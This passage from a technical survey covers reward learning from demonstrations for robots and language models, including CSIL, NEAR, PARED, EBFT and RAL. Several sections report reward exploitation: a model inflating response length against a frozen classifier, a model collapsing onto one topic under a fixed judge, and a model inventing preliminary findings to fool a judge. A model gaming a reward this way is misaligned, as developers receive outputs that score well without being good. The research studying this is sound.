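The sign of the reward also matters, as it does with GAIL. For tasks that end on success, the team subtracted the largest possible reward, so that every step's reward is negative and the robot gains nothing by delaying.

### CSIL's experiments

Watson and colleagues compared the methods on two small grid problems that allowed exact calculation. They trained each method without wind, then tested it with a random "wind" disturbance that the demonstrations didn't include.

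| Problem | Expert | Cloning | IQ-Learn | GAIL | CSIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many starting states, still | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.244 | 0.253 | 0.257 |
| Many starting states, wind | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.107 |
| One starting state, still | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| One starting state, wind | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 0.044 |

The last row shows the benefit of further training most clearly. Cloning reproduced the expert's path perfectly but failed once the wind blew it off course, while CSIL recovered most of the expert's return. GAIL did almost as well, so CSIL's advantage here is mainly that it is simpler.

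On the standard robot tasks, CSIL came close to the best baseline for each task and dataset size over ten seeds. Its advantage was larger with a 27-dimensional robot hand, where the min-max methods were unstable and CSIL matched or beat its own clone. It needed up to 200 human demonstrations to solve tasks that involved lifting, placing and fitting objects. It solved the easier of these from camera images but not the hardest, on which the clone also failed.

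CSIL depends heavily on the quality of its clone, as the humanoid task shows. Cloning did poorly on the task's 376-dimensional state even with all 200 available demonstrations, and CSIL didn't learn to walk reliably. PWIL trained a humanoid to run from one subsampled demonstration. The two experiments used different experts, but PWIL's reward doesn't depend on how well the expert can be cloned.

### Fine-tuning a large robot model

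This dependence becomes an advantage when a good clone already exists. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses CSIL++, an improved version of CSIL, to fine-tune pi-0.5, a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. Scherer, Watson and colleagues froze pi-0.5, cloned a small policy from 200 demonstrations per task, defined a fixed reward from that policy, and then trained the policy further. The robot carries out the average of the two models' actions.

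The table gives median success rates over five seeds. ResFit uses a reward for success to train a small correction to the large model. The "sparse reward" column gives results for the same small policy and initial data as CSIL++, but with a reward of −1 per step until the task is done.

| Task | pi-0.5 | pi-0.5, ten times the data | CSIL++ | ResFit | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | – | 96% | 96% | 82% |
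| Coffee | 78% | 90% | 98% | 100% | 5% |
| Mug cleanup | 68% | 76% | 80% | 94% | 10% |
| Threading | 14% | 2% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Nut assembly | 22% | 54% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Hammer cleanup | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 12% |

CSIL++ was the only fine-tuning method that never ended below pi-0.5, and it avoided the early drop in performance that the others showed on most tasks. The abstract reports at least 90% success on five tasks, but these figures show this for only four. The comparison with the sparse reward does not isolate the effect of the reward, because CSIL++ also penalises departures from the clone, which alone could prevent much of the loss in performance.

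On a real robot pushing a cube along a track, CSIL++ came close to perfect after 50,000 steps, about 28 minutes of practice. Training pi-0.5 on another 50,000 steps of expert data instead brought it to only about 50%.

### Rewards from denoising models

A newer group of methods borrows from diffusion models. They add random noise to expert data and train a network to predict the noise. The network learns the score, the gradient of the data's log-density, by regression and without a discriminator. In some methods, the network outputs a single number, the energy, whose gradient gives the score. With the right sign, the energy is the log-density plus a constant, so it's high where expert data are common.

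*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) uses this energy as the reward. It trains the energy model only on the expert's state transitions, before reinforcement learning starts. Heavy noise spreads the energy over a wide region, so the learner gets a useful signal even early in training, and light noise makes the signal precise. NEAR starts with heavy noise and switches to lighter noise as the learner's return improves, or back to heavier noise if the return falls.

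On motion-capture data for a simulated humanoid, NEAR performed about as well as AMP, an adversarial method. With 74 walking clips, both had an average pose error of 0.51. With a single clip, NEAR's error was higher than AMP's, at 0.66 against 0.41 for a "mummy walk" and 0.78 against 0.58 for a spin kick. NEAR has to learn the whole distribution of motions, whereas AMP only has to classify them.

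A fixed density has a more basic limitation. The reverse KL between occupancy measures can be written as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) = -\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log \rho_E] - H(\rho_\pi),$$

where $H(\rho_\pi)$ is the entropy of the learner's occupancy measure. The energy supplies only the first term. The usual entropy bonus rewards varied actions within a state but not visits to varied states, so a learner can score well by lingering where the expert was most often. Diwan and colleagues report that NEAR can settle into poor behaviour when the data contain the same movement in both directions, which is what one would expect if stepping back and forth scores well. PWIL avoids this by using up the expert's mass.

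SMILING, from *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), models the learner as well as the expert. It fits the expert's score once, and in every round refits a second model to states from all the learner's earlier policies. The cost of a state is the expert model's error in predicting the noise minus the learner model's error, so states typical of the learner but not of the expert have a high cost. When the two distributions match, the cost is zero everywhere, so the final reward, like GAIL's, can't be used to train a new policy.

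Wu and colleagues present diffusion as a non-adversarial alternative, although they write their own objective as a two-player zero-sum game. Their method, SMILING, replaces the discriminator with a regression that is easier to train. They prove that the gap between the expert's and the learner's returns grows only linearly with the horizon. If either return varies little, the gap also shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ expert samples, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$. With five state-only demonstrations, SMILING clearly outperformed the baselines, including DAC and IQ-Learn, on five of six control tasks. On the sixth, a running cheetah, DAC learned faster at first but later became unstable.

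*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to actions. Its model, EnergyFlow, uses only expert data to learn an energy for each action in a given state. For a soft-optimal expert, the slope of $\log \pi_E$ with respect to the action equals the slope of $Q/\alpha$, because $V$ doesn't depend on the action. The energy therefore recovers $Q$ only up to an unknown constant for each state.

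That constant makes EnergyFlow's output harder to use as a reward than CSIL's. A clone's probabilities add up to 1, which fixes the constant and makes the log-ratio a properly shaped reward. Energies have no such constraint, so if the constant were 10 too high in one state, an agent would gain by staying there. Ji and colleagues subtract a baseline in each state so that the reward only compares actions within that state. They report that this reward trains policies better than adversarial and likelihood-based rewards do.

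### When a fixed reward is wrong

| Method | Refits its model to the learner's data? | What else changes the reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| PWIL | No | Expert mass used up within the episode |
| CSIL, basic algorithm | No | Nothing |
| CSIL, robot experiments | Yes, towards neutral | Nothing |
| CSIL++ | No | Nothing |
| NEAR | No | Noise level |
| EnergyFlow | No | Nothing |
| SMILING | Yes, every round | Nothing |

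A fixed reward rule gives the policy a stable target. Rewards stored with old experience stay valid, so data-efficient algorithms can reuse them. Developers can also inspect the reward before any robot moves, and a good initial policy is less likely to deteriorate.

The drawback is that training the policy doesn't correct mistakes in the reward. Suppose the A/B agent has a third button, C, that the expert never pressed, and the reward model extrapolates to a reward of 2 for it. With rewards of 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, a soft-optimal learner presses C 79% of the time. ML-IRL would lower C's reward by 0.79 in the first step of size 1, because the learner presses C far more often than the expert does. Under a fixed reward, the learner keeps pressing C however much experience it collects.

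How serious this is depends on how the reward behaves away from the data. PWIL is the safest in this respect because its reward falls towards zero as the distance to the unused demonstrations grows. It can still fail if the distance ignores something important, such as whether a gripper is holding the object. CSIL relies on a network that only approximately returns to neutral away from the data. Adjusting its reward helps when demonstrations are scarce, which is the most direct evidence that policies exploit such errors. NEAR's energy is poorly defined beyond the reach of its noise, and its returns often dropped when the noise level changed.

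CSIL's adjustment is a reasonable compromise because it cancels false rewards in the states the learner visits, without a new min-max optimisation over the whole reward. But neither a fixed reward nor this adjustment distinguishes good demonstrations from bad ones. Scherer and colleagues warn that if the demonstrators hesitate, CSIL++ will reinforce the hesitation.

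## Rewards learned from demonstrations in language models

Developers of language models, like Scherer and colleagues with their robot model, start with a capable pretrained model and a collection of demonstrations, here good answers to prompts. They normally use the answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce them. Learning a reward from the same answers can either replace supervised fine-tuning or follow it.

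### Text as a sequence of decisions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process without a reward. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt. An action is the next token, which is a word or part of one, and the transition adds it to the text. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". A special token ends the episode.

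Transitions in text generation are deterministic, so IQ-Learn no longer accidentally penalises uncertain outcomes, and f-IRL's trajectory formula is exact for any given prompt. However, a robot that strays can return to the expert's path, while a language model's wrong word stays in every later state, even if the model goes on to correct it.

One can also treat a whole response as a single action. The A/B case is then a prompt with two possible answers.

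### What fine-tuning already matches

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it. This is behavioural cloning, so it minimises the forward KL from the demonstrators' distribution of responses to the model's.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that matching occupancy measures asks for more than this, because the model must also reach the states that the expert reaches. For the forward KL, however, the extra requirement changes nothing in text. A state is a string of earlier tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs. Adding up the terms gives

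$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

which is the discounted cloning loss plus a constant. (In robotics the two sides usually differ, because many paths lead to the same state.) Any advantage of reward learning must therefore come from using another divergence, or from how an imperfect model generalises from limited data.

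Imperfect models drift as they continue their own text. Braverman and colleagues (2019), cited in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), found that a model's uncertainty about its next token grows, although a perfect model's would stay stable. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) prefer inverse reinforcement learning partly because cloning errors grow quadratically with length. The linear bound of Foster and colleagues weakens that argument only for deterministic experts, and people are not deterministic, since they answer the same question in many ways.

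### IQ-Learn as fine-tuning with a penalty

Wulfmeier and colleagues wrote the loss of offline IQ-Learn, which is the cloning loss plus a penalty on squared rewards, in terms of a language model's probabilities:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[ -\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2 \Big].$$

The squared bracket is the implied reward, and setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

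The method needs no extra network. A language model already outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat the numbers as Q-values and compute $V$ from them. Fine-tuning alone leaves $V$ undetermined, because adding the same constant to every number in a state doesn't change the probabilities. The penalty, a temporal-difference term, fixes these constants by tying each state's value to the next state's.

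The penalty also makes the model's choices more even. In the A/B case, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the 68% found earlier for IQ-Learn, and $\lambda = 0.1$ gives 76%, compared with the expert's 80%. Some of the extra diversity reported below may come from this effect.

The experiments used T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and Google's PaLM 2 Gecko. The tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), two kinds of summarisation (XSum and TL;DR) and English-to-German translation. With T5, Wulfmeier and colleagues found small gains over fine-tuning in task performance, clearest in mathematics, and larger gains in diversity, which they measured by how much a model's outputs overlap. With PaLM 2, IQ-Learn scored higher than fine-tuning on all three tasks when sampling at low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens. At lower accuracy, fine-tuning was just as good over part of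 the trade-off between quality and diversity.

Flattening can't be the whole explanation, because adding an entropy bonus to fine-tuning increased diversity but greatly reduced accuracy. IQ-Learn also resisted overfitting. On the smallest subsets of XSum, the fine-tuned model's scores fell as training continued, while IQ-Learn's did not. This suggests that the penalty helps mainly as a regulariser, which is consistent with the identity above.

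IQ-Learn's other advantage was its cost. The table gives milliseconds per update.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| Offline IQ-Learn | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling one batch of text | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

GAIL and online IQ-Learn also need extra computation for sampling. GAIL was hard to stabilise. On T5 it had to start from a fine-tuned model, and on PaLM 2 it remained very difficult to train. Adding fresh samples to IQ-Learn made outputs more diverse but barely improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the small accuracy gain to the model's inability to undo a token once it is generated. In a toy problem where the agent could return to its path after a mistake, online training raised the success rate by over 11%. When the agent couldn't return, the difference was within the margin of error.

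They then checked whether the implied reward tracks quality, by correlating its total over each generated text with standard task scores.

| Task and score | Online IQ-Learn | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The fine-tuning column is a weak baseline, because the implied reward contains $V$, which fine-tuning leaves arbitrary. The correlations also compare answers to different prompts, so a reward that was only higher on easy prompts could still correlate well. They don't establish that the reward gives the better of two answers to the same prompt a higher score, which training a new model on it would require.

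The 2026 methods described below replace token-level Q-functions with scores for a complete answer or a short stretch of text. They all sample from the model during training, which requires computation that offline IQ-Learn avoided.

### Training a reward alongside the model

A few months before Wulfmeier and colleagues, Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, adapted ML-IRL to language models. They treat a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action and, like CSIL, penalise departures from a reference model, here with weight $\beta$. For a given reward, the best model is then

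$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and training looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely under this model. Like ML-IRL, the problem is equivalent to a max-min problem.

Li and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, a reference model that gives each a probability of one third, and a single demonstration of the third answer. Fine-tuning raises the probability of that answer to 100%. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, the new method raises it less. With $R/\beta = 2$, the demonstrated answer gets 79% and the others 11% each. (The paper prints twice the correct probability for the other two, so its three values add up to more than 1.) The difference from fine-tuning comes entirely from the cap on the reward. Without the cap, the best reward for the third answer is infinite and the result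 is the same as fine-tuning. In practice, the limits of the reward network have to serve as the cap.

The first algorithm, RFT, trains an explicit reward network with the same kind of alternating updates as ML-IRL. The second, IRFT, has no reward network and closely resembles SPIN, a self-play method that trains a model to favour demonstrations over its own earlier outputs.

In one test, Li and colleagues trained only on the preferred responses from a dataset of human preferences. On held-out pairs, both algorithms gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, while fine-tuning did the opposite. They also report an increase from 59.47% to 61.03% on a public leaderboard, a modest gain for a more complicated training loop.

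Zeng, Viano and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Li's, recommend changing the reward update because the original objective can grow without limit. They subtract the reward of the model's own response from the demonstration's reward and pass the difference through a log-sigmoid function. The update then resembles learning from preference pairs in which the demonstration is always preferred.

With this change, a reward network that fully minimises the loss outputs the log density ratio, so its reward goes out of date once the learner changes, as in adversarial methods. In the A/B case with a 50% reference model and $\beta = 1$, full optimisation would make the learner alternate between 80% and 50%, so the reward steps still need to be small.

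### PARED: a reward on eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use a reward that a person can inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, both from another language model, Gemma 3 27B
- the shares of five topics, which a topic model infers from the words used
- the length in tokens.

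A logistic classifier takes these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, and learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's responses. The reward is $\log D$, where $D$ is the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. This is the GAIL-heuristic reward, but its bias towards ending episodes early does no harm here because PARED gives each response only one score.

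The model trains on this reward with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its initial policy.

In the main version, PARED refits the classifier with every batch of new responses. Each fit gives half the weight to the original data and half to recent responses and their matching demonstrations. This makes PARED an adversarial method, as Wiliński and colleagues describe it. Its reward fades as the model approaches the demonstrations.

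The classifier can detect only differences in the averages of its 44 terms. When those averages agree, its best output is one half for every response, even if the responses differ greatly in ways the features don't capture.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from other AI models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 responses, half for adults and half for children, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned from them. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Qwen model. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won, excluding ties.

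| Training signal | Starting from the original model | Starting from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | – |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| DPO, with demonstrations as the preferred responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED worked best as a second step after fine-tuning. With only 500 demonstrations, it reached about 65% from either starting point, against 58% for fine-tuning alone. Results were weaker on a second model, Gemma 3 4B, where PARED reached 61.8% after fine-tuning, while simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9%. Learning from demonstrations how to weigh the features therefore helped on the first model but hurt on Gemma.

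Closer imitation also seems unlikely to explain the best result. During further training with PARED, the fine-tuned Qwen model's win rate rose, but the measured distance between its features and the demonstrations' tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may reflect the judge's preferences in style or length.

### Matching features without a classifier

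Jelassi and colleagues also compare responses through fixed features, but their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), trains no classifier. The model writes several continuations of a text, each usually eight tokens long. A frozen copy of the original model converts each of these, and the real continuation, into a long vector $\phi$ of internal activations. EBFT minimises the squared distance between the average vector of the model's continuations and that of the real continuation.

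The gradient of this loss is an ordinary policy gradient with the reward

$$r(\hat y) = 2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\phi(y) - 2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi}[\phi(\tilde y)],$$

where $y$ is the real continuation and $\hat y$ the model's. The first term rewards similarity to the real text. The second penalises similarity to the model's other continuations, which discourages it from repeating one safe answer.

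EBFT avoids the two-player game because its inner problem has an exact solution, so it doesn't need a second network to search for one. If the test functions in an adversarial method are weighted sums of fixed features, with a limit on the size of the weights, the best test function has weights that point along the difference between the two average feature vectors. Its value is the distance between them.

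EBFT's reward still falls to zero once the learner matches the demonstrations. If the features in the A/B case record only which answer the learner gave, the average reward is 0.6 for A and −0.6 for B when the learner chooses A 50% of the time, and zero for both when it chooses A 80% of the time. EBFT therefore avoids min-max optimisation but, like GAIL, leaves no reward for training another model.

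The experiments also whiten the features, rescaling them so that a few dominant directions don't control the loss. In the A/B case, this turns the loss into the chi-squared divergence, which is 0.36. Half of that is 0.18, close to the forward KL of 0.19. The two values are close whenever the distributions are near each other, so whitened EBFT has approximately the same objective as fine-tuning but trains on the model's own text. The correspondence is looser with long feature vectors and few samples.

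Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that directly rewarded passing unit tests for code and BLEU score for translation. Code accuracy below is the share of problems solved on the first attempt when the model always picks the most likely next token, and translation quality is the COMET score. Lower cross-entropy means the model predicts held-out demonstrations better.

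| | Fine-tuning | Direct score | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with instructions, accuracy | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Code with instructions, cross-entropy | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Raw code, accuracy | 50.4% | – | 54.8% |
| Translation, quality | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Translation, cross-entropy | 1.782 | 2.454 | 1.670 |

EBFT reached lower cross-entropy than fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning optimises cross-entropy directly. The best runs could include a cross-entropy term in the loss, but on code with instructions EBFT reached about 0.25 without one. Every method trained for two epochs, but EBFT used more computation because its updates include sampling. A comparison with equal computing time, or with stronger regularisation for fine-tuning, would make the result easier to interpret.

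The choice of feature network matters less than one might expect. A network with random weights did only modestly worse than a pretrained one, and a 7-billion-parameter network did no better than one with 1.5 billion. Removing the whitening hurt performance much more.

### The case for a judge that keeps learning

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, return to full adversarial training. They argue that a fixed reward becomes brittle when a model optimises it directly, because the model finds answers that score well without being good. A judge trained alongside the model can correct this. Once the model has copied superficial features such as length and formatting, the judge must find deeper differences between the model's answers and the reference samples, so the training works as a curriculum.

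Bou and colleagues call their method reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). The model reasons and then gives a final answer. A separate language model, the judge, receives only the prompt and the answer. The model's only reward is the judge's estimated probability that the answer is a reference answer. The demonstrations don't need to include reasoning because the judge never receives it. The researchers pause the judge's training when its accuracy gets too high, since a judge that is always right gives the model little to learn from.

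They first tested RAL on tasks with checkable answers, using the checker only for evaluation.

| Task | Model size | Judge size | RAL | Checker as reward | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.6B | 4B | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 1.7B | 32B | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.449 |
| Molecular formulas | 8B | 32B | 0.816 | 0.679 | 0.945 |

It is impressive that a learned judge can replace an exact checker, but the comparisons favour RAL in some respects. The first two differences from the checker are within the margins of error, and Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the baselines. They also reported each method's best result on the evaluation set. RAL also depends on a capable judge. When the judge was the same size as the model, the scores on the first two tasks fell to 0.861 and 0.718. The multiplication run sampled about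 three million answers from a dataset of 20,000 problems.

Reasoning explains most of the gap between fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning methods. The fine-tuned models learned from final answers alone and had to answer without intermediate steps, so a 0.6-billion-parameter model had to give the seven- or eight-digit answer to a multiplication problem directly. On molecular formulas, where intermediate steps seem to matter less, fine-tuning beat both reinforcement learning methods.

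The hardest task was to write a grant abstract from its title, in the style of applications to the US National Institutes of Health. A 32-billion-parameter model was trained against a 235-billion-parameter judge. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and had to identify the generated one, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Biomedical researchers were wrong 55% of the time with RAL, 44% with the untrained model and 37% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A panel of five language models was wrong 35% of the time with RAL and at most 4% with any other model.

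A generated abstract can resemble a real one without being good. The later outputs included preliminary findings, which the model must have invented because it was given only a title. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the model and the judge real results. They also report that training on this task was unstable, with repeated drops and recoveries.

### Refitting against freezing

The language-model studies differ in almost everything that could affect their results.

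| Method | Reward during training | Largest model trained | Main evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IQ-Learn | Computed from the model itself | 3B | Task scores and diversity |
| RFT and IRFT | Separate network, or computed from the model | 7B | Leaderboard |
| PARED | Classifier, refitted every batch | 4B | One language-model judge |
| EBFT | Formula, recomputed every batch | 7B | Unit tests and translation scores |
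| RAL | Language-model judge, trained throughout | 32B | Checkers, human and model judges |

In one experiment by Bou and colleagues, a model had to write plausible research abstracts, and all the reference abstracts were biomedical. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of 128 final abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed diverse. The first result is an example of a model exploiting a fixed reward, but the two judges differed in more than whether they kept learning. Haiku had never trained on the references. It also chose between two abstracts and gave a reward of 1 or 0, whereas the trained judge gave each abstract a probability. The experiment did not test a judge that trained on the references first and then stayed fixed.

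Wiliński and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They trained PARED both with the usual refitting and with a classifier that they fitted once and then froze, keeping the features, starting model and training algorithm the same. The win rates are again measured against the original model.

| Features | Starting model | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
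| All eight | Fine-tuned | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The frozen reward failed badly in only one case. Its coefficients show that the first classifier had learned to rate longer responses as more likely to be demonstrations. The fine-tuned model's average response therefore grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the frozen classifier usually rated the model's responses as more expert-like than the expert's. With refitting, the average length stayed near 650 tokens.

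Removing length from the features worked almost as well as refitting. The danger of a fixed reward therefore depends on whether it includes something the model can push far beyond its level in the demonstrations, as in the earlier example of the third button. With eight named features, a developer can find and remove such a weakness. That is much harder with a neural network that reads raw text, so Bou and colleagues' argument for continued training is stronger in their setting than in PARED's.

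Even this test covers only one model, one judge and one training run per condition. It also measures the effect of freezing a reward, a more drastic change than removing the min-max game. None of these studies compares a reward that accumulates corrections, like those of f-IRL and ML-IRL, with an adversarial one using the same features, data and computing budget.

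## Which reward is recovered, and whether it can be reused

A reward that is still informative after training can be used to train another policy, either in the same environment or after the environment has changed, for instance on a robot with a different body. Reuse in a changed environment demands much more of the reward, and demonstrations from a single environment are often not enough to determine whether a reward is suitable for it.

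### One free number per state

A soft-optimal expert's policy satisfies $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Because $V(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, the policy determines the differences between Q-values in that state but not their overall level. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward has 40 unknown values. The policy gives three independent constraints per state, 30 in total, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom.

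These free numbers correspond exactly to potential shaping, which never changes the soft-optimal policy. If two rewards produce the same policy, their Q-functions can differ only by some number $c(s)$ in each state, and their values $V$ differ by the same number. Subtracting one reward's equation for $Q$ from the other's gives

$$r_2(s,a) - r_1(s,a) = c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')].$$

Kang credits the proof that no other differences are possible to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in econometrics and to Cao and colleagues (2021) in machine learning.

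If the reward is a weighted sum of features, fewer directions may be free. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find them from the curvature matrix of the maximum-entropy objective. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when this matrix maps their difference to zero. In the A/B case, with one weight per outcome, the matrix at the expert's policy is

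$$0.16 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The curvature matrix maps $(1,1)$ to zero, so adding the same amount to both rewards has no visible effect. When the matrix maps no nonzero vector to zero, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. But they weight this error by the curvature, so a feature that barely affects behaviour in the training environment can still have a badly estimated weight. That weight may matter a great deal in another environment.

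### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose an agent moves between rooms A and B. In either room, the left button leads to A and the right button to B. The discount factor is 0.5, and the expert presses left 80% of the time in both rooms.

One reward that explains this gives 2.77 for every step in A and nothing in B. Being in A then has a value 2.77 higher than being in B, and discounting halves that difference to 1.39 when the agent chooses. Another reward gives 1.39 for pressing left in either room. The two rewards differ by shaping, with $c(A) = -2.77$ and $c(B) = 0$, and both make a soft-optimal agent press left 80% of the time.

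If the wires are swapped so that left leads to B, an agent trained on the first reward presses right 80% of the time and still spends 80% of its time in A. An agent trained on the second keeps pressing left and spends only 20% of its time in A. The second reward is wrong if the expert wanted to be in A, and the first is wrong if the expert simply liked the left button, but both fit the demonstrations equally well.

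With a smaller change, where each button leads to the wrong room 10% of the time, the retrained agents behave similarly, pressing left 75% and 80% of the time. Slightly altered dynamics are therefore a weak test of whether a method found the right reward.

### Assuming that only the state matters

One way to remove the ambiguity is to require a reward that depends only on the state. In the two rooms, $c(s) - \gamma c(s')$ must then be the same for both buttons, so $c(A) = c(B)$ and only a constant remains free. f-IRL's reward network depends only on the state, as does the term $g(s)$ in AIRL's score $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$.

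Kang lists what AIRL needs for $g$ to equal the true reward plus a constant:

- The true reward depends only on the state, as do $g$ and $h$.
- Every action has a single possible result.
- The transitions cover all the states and link them together, in a sense explained below.
- Training reaches the exact optimum, where the learner matches the expert and the classifier is the best possible one.

The proof is short. At the optimum, AIRL's score equals $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, which is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Write $\delta = g - r$ and $\Delta = h - V$ for the errors in the two parts. Setting the two expressions equal gives

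$$\delta(s) - \Delta(s) + \gamma \Delta(s') = 0$$

for every transition. If two actions lead from $s$ to different states, only the last term changes, so $\Delta$ must be equal at those two states. Call such states linked. If chains of links connect all the states, $\Delta$ is a constant $k$ and $\delta$ is $(1-\gamma)k$ everywhere.

Even a simple building can have states that aren't linked. Suppose the agent makes its choice in a hallway, visits A or B, and always returns to the hallway. A and B are linked, but the hallway isn't linked to either. The expert's choices show how much higher the reward is in A than in B, but not whether the hallway's reward is higher than both. This matters if someone later adds an action for staying in the hallway. Ni and colleagues call the linking condition mild and say that all their robot tasks can satisfy it, whereas Kang warns that deterministic systems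 with little branching routinely fail it.

Random transitions cause a different problem. For example, three rooms, L, M and H, might each have a safe button that leads to M and a gamble that leads to L or H with equal probability. Raising H's reward by 1 and lowering L's by 1 leaves the gamble's average value unchanged, so the expert behaves the same way. If the odds were unequal, the original and altered rewards could lead to different behaviour. For random environments, Kang therefore also requires that only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action.

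This example also contradicts the recovery theorem that Ni and colleagues state for f-IRL. Their version requires only that the states are linked, where any transition with positive probability counts as a link, and all three rooms here are linked. The theorem is correct when transitions are deterministic.

f-IRL matches only how often each state occurs, but for an expert with a state-only reward that is enough to match the actions too. If the frequencies agree, expert and learner collect the same total under the true reward, and also under the learned one. Each of them maximises one of these rewards plus entropy, so neither can have less entropy than the other. The learner is therefore soft-optimal for the true reward as well, and there is only one such policy.

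Restricting the reward to states is a drawback when actions matter in themselves. For instance, a state-only reward can't represent the effort of a movement unless the next state reflects that effort.

### Letting the algorithm choose

IQ-Learn allows rewards that depend on actions, so all the free numbers remain. Only the penalty on the reward's size separates the equivalent rewards, and Kang points out that this penalty reflects a preference rather than evidence about the expert.

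In the two rooms, a very small squared penalty keeps the policy close to 80% and selects, from the equivalent rewards, the one with the smallest average square. That reward is 0.55 higher in A than in B, and 1.11 higher for left than for right. After the wires are swapped, an agent trained on this reward presses left 70% of the time and spends 30% of its time in A. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the dynamics.

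ML-IRL has no such penalty, but its initial reward can have the same effect. Each update adds to the reward a multiple of the difference between the expert's occupancy measure and the learner's. Shaping doesn't change the return gap between two policies in the same environment, so these updates are perpendicular to every shaping direction. If the reward has a separate value for each state and action and starts at zero, training therefore ends at the reward with the smallest sum of squares among those equivalent up to shaping. In the two rooms, this is IQ-Learn's compromise up to a constant. With a neural network, the outcome depends on the architecture and the training and is harder to predict.

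An explicit reward network therefore doesn't guarantee a transferable reward, but it makes it easy to leave actions out of the reward function. Chen and colleagues left them out when they tested PIRO on a 7-by-7 grid whose true reward was minus the distance to a target. The learned reward closely resembled the true one, and the learner scored −8.48 compared with the expert's −9.24.

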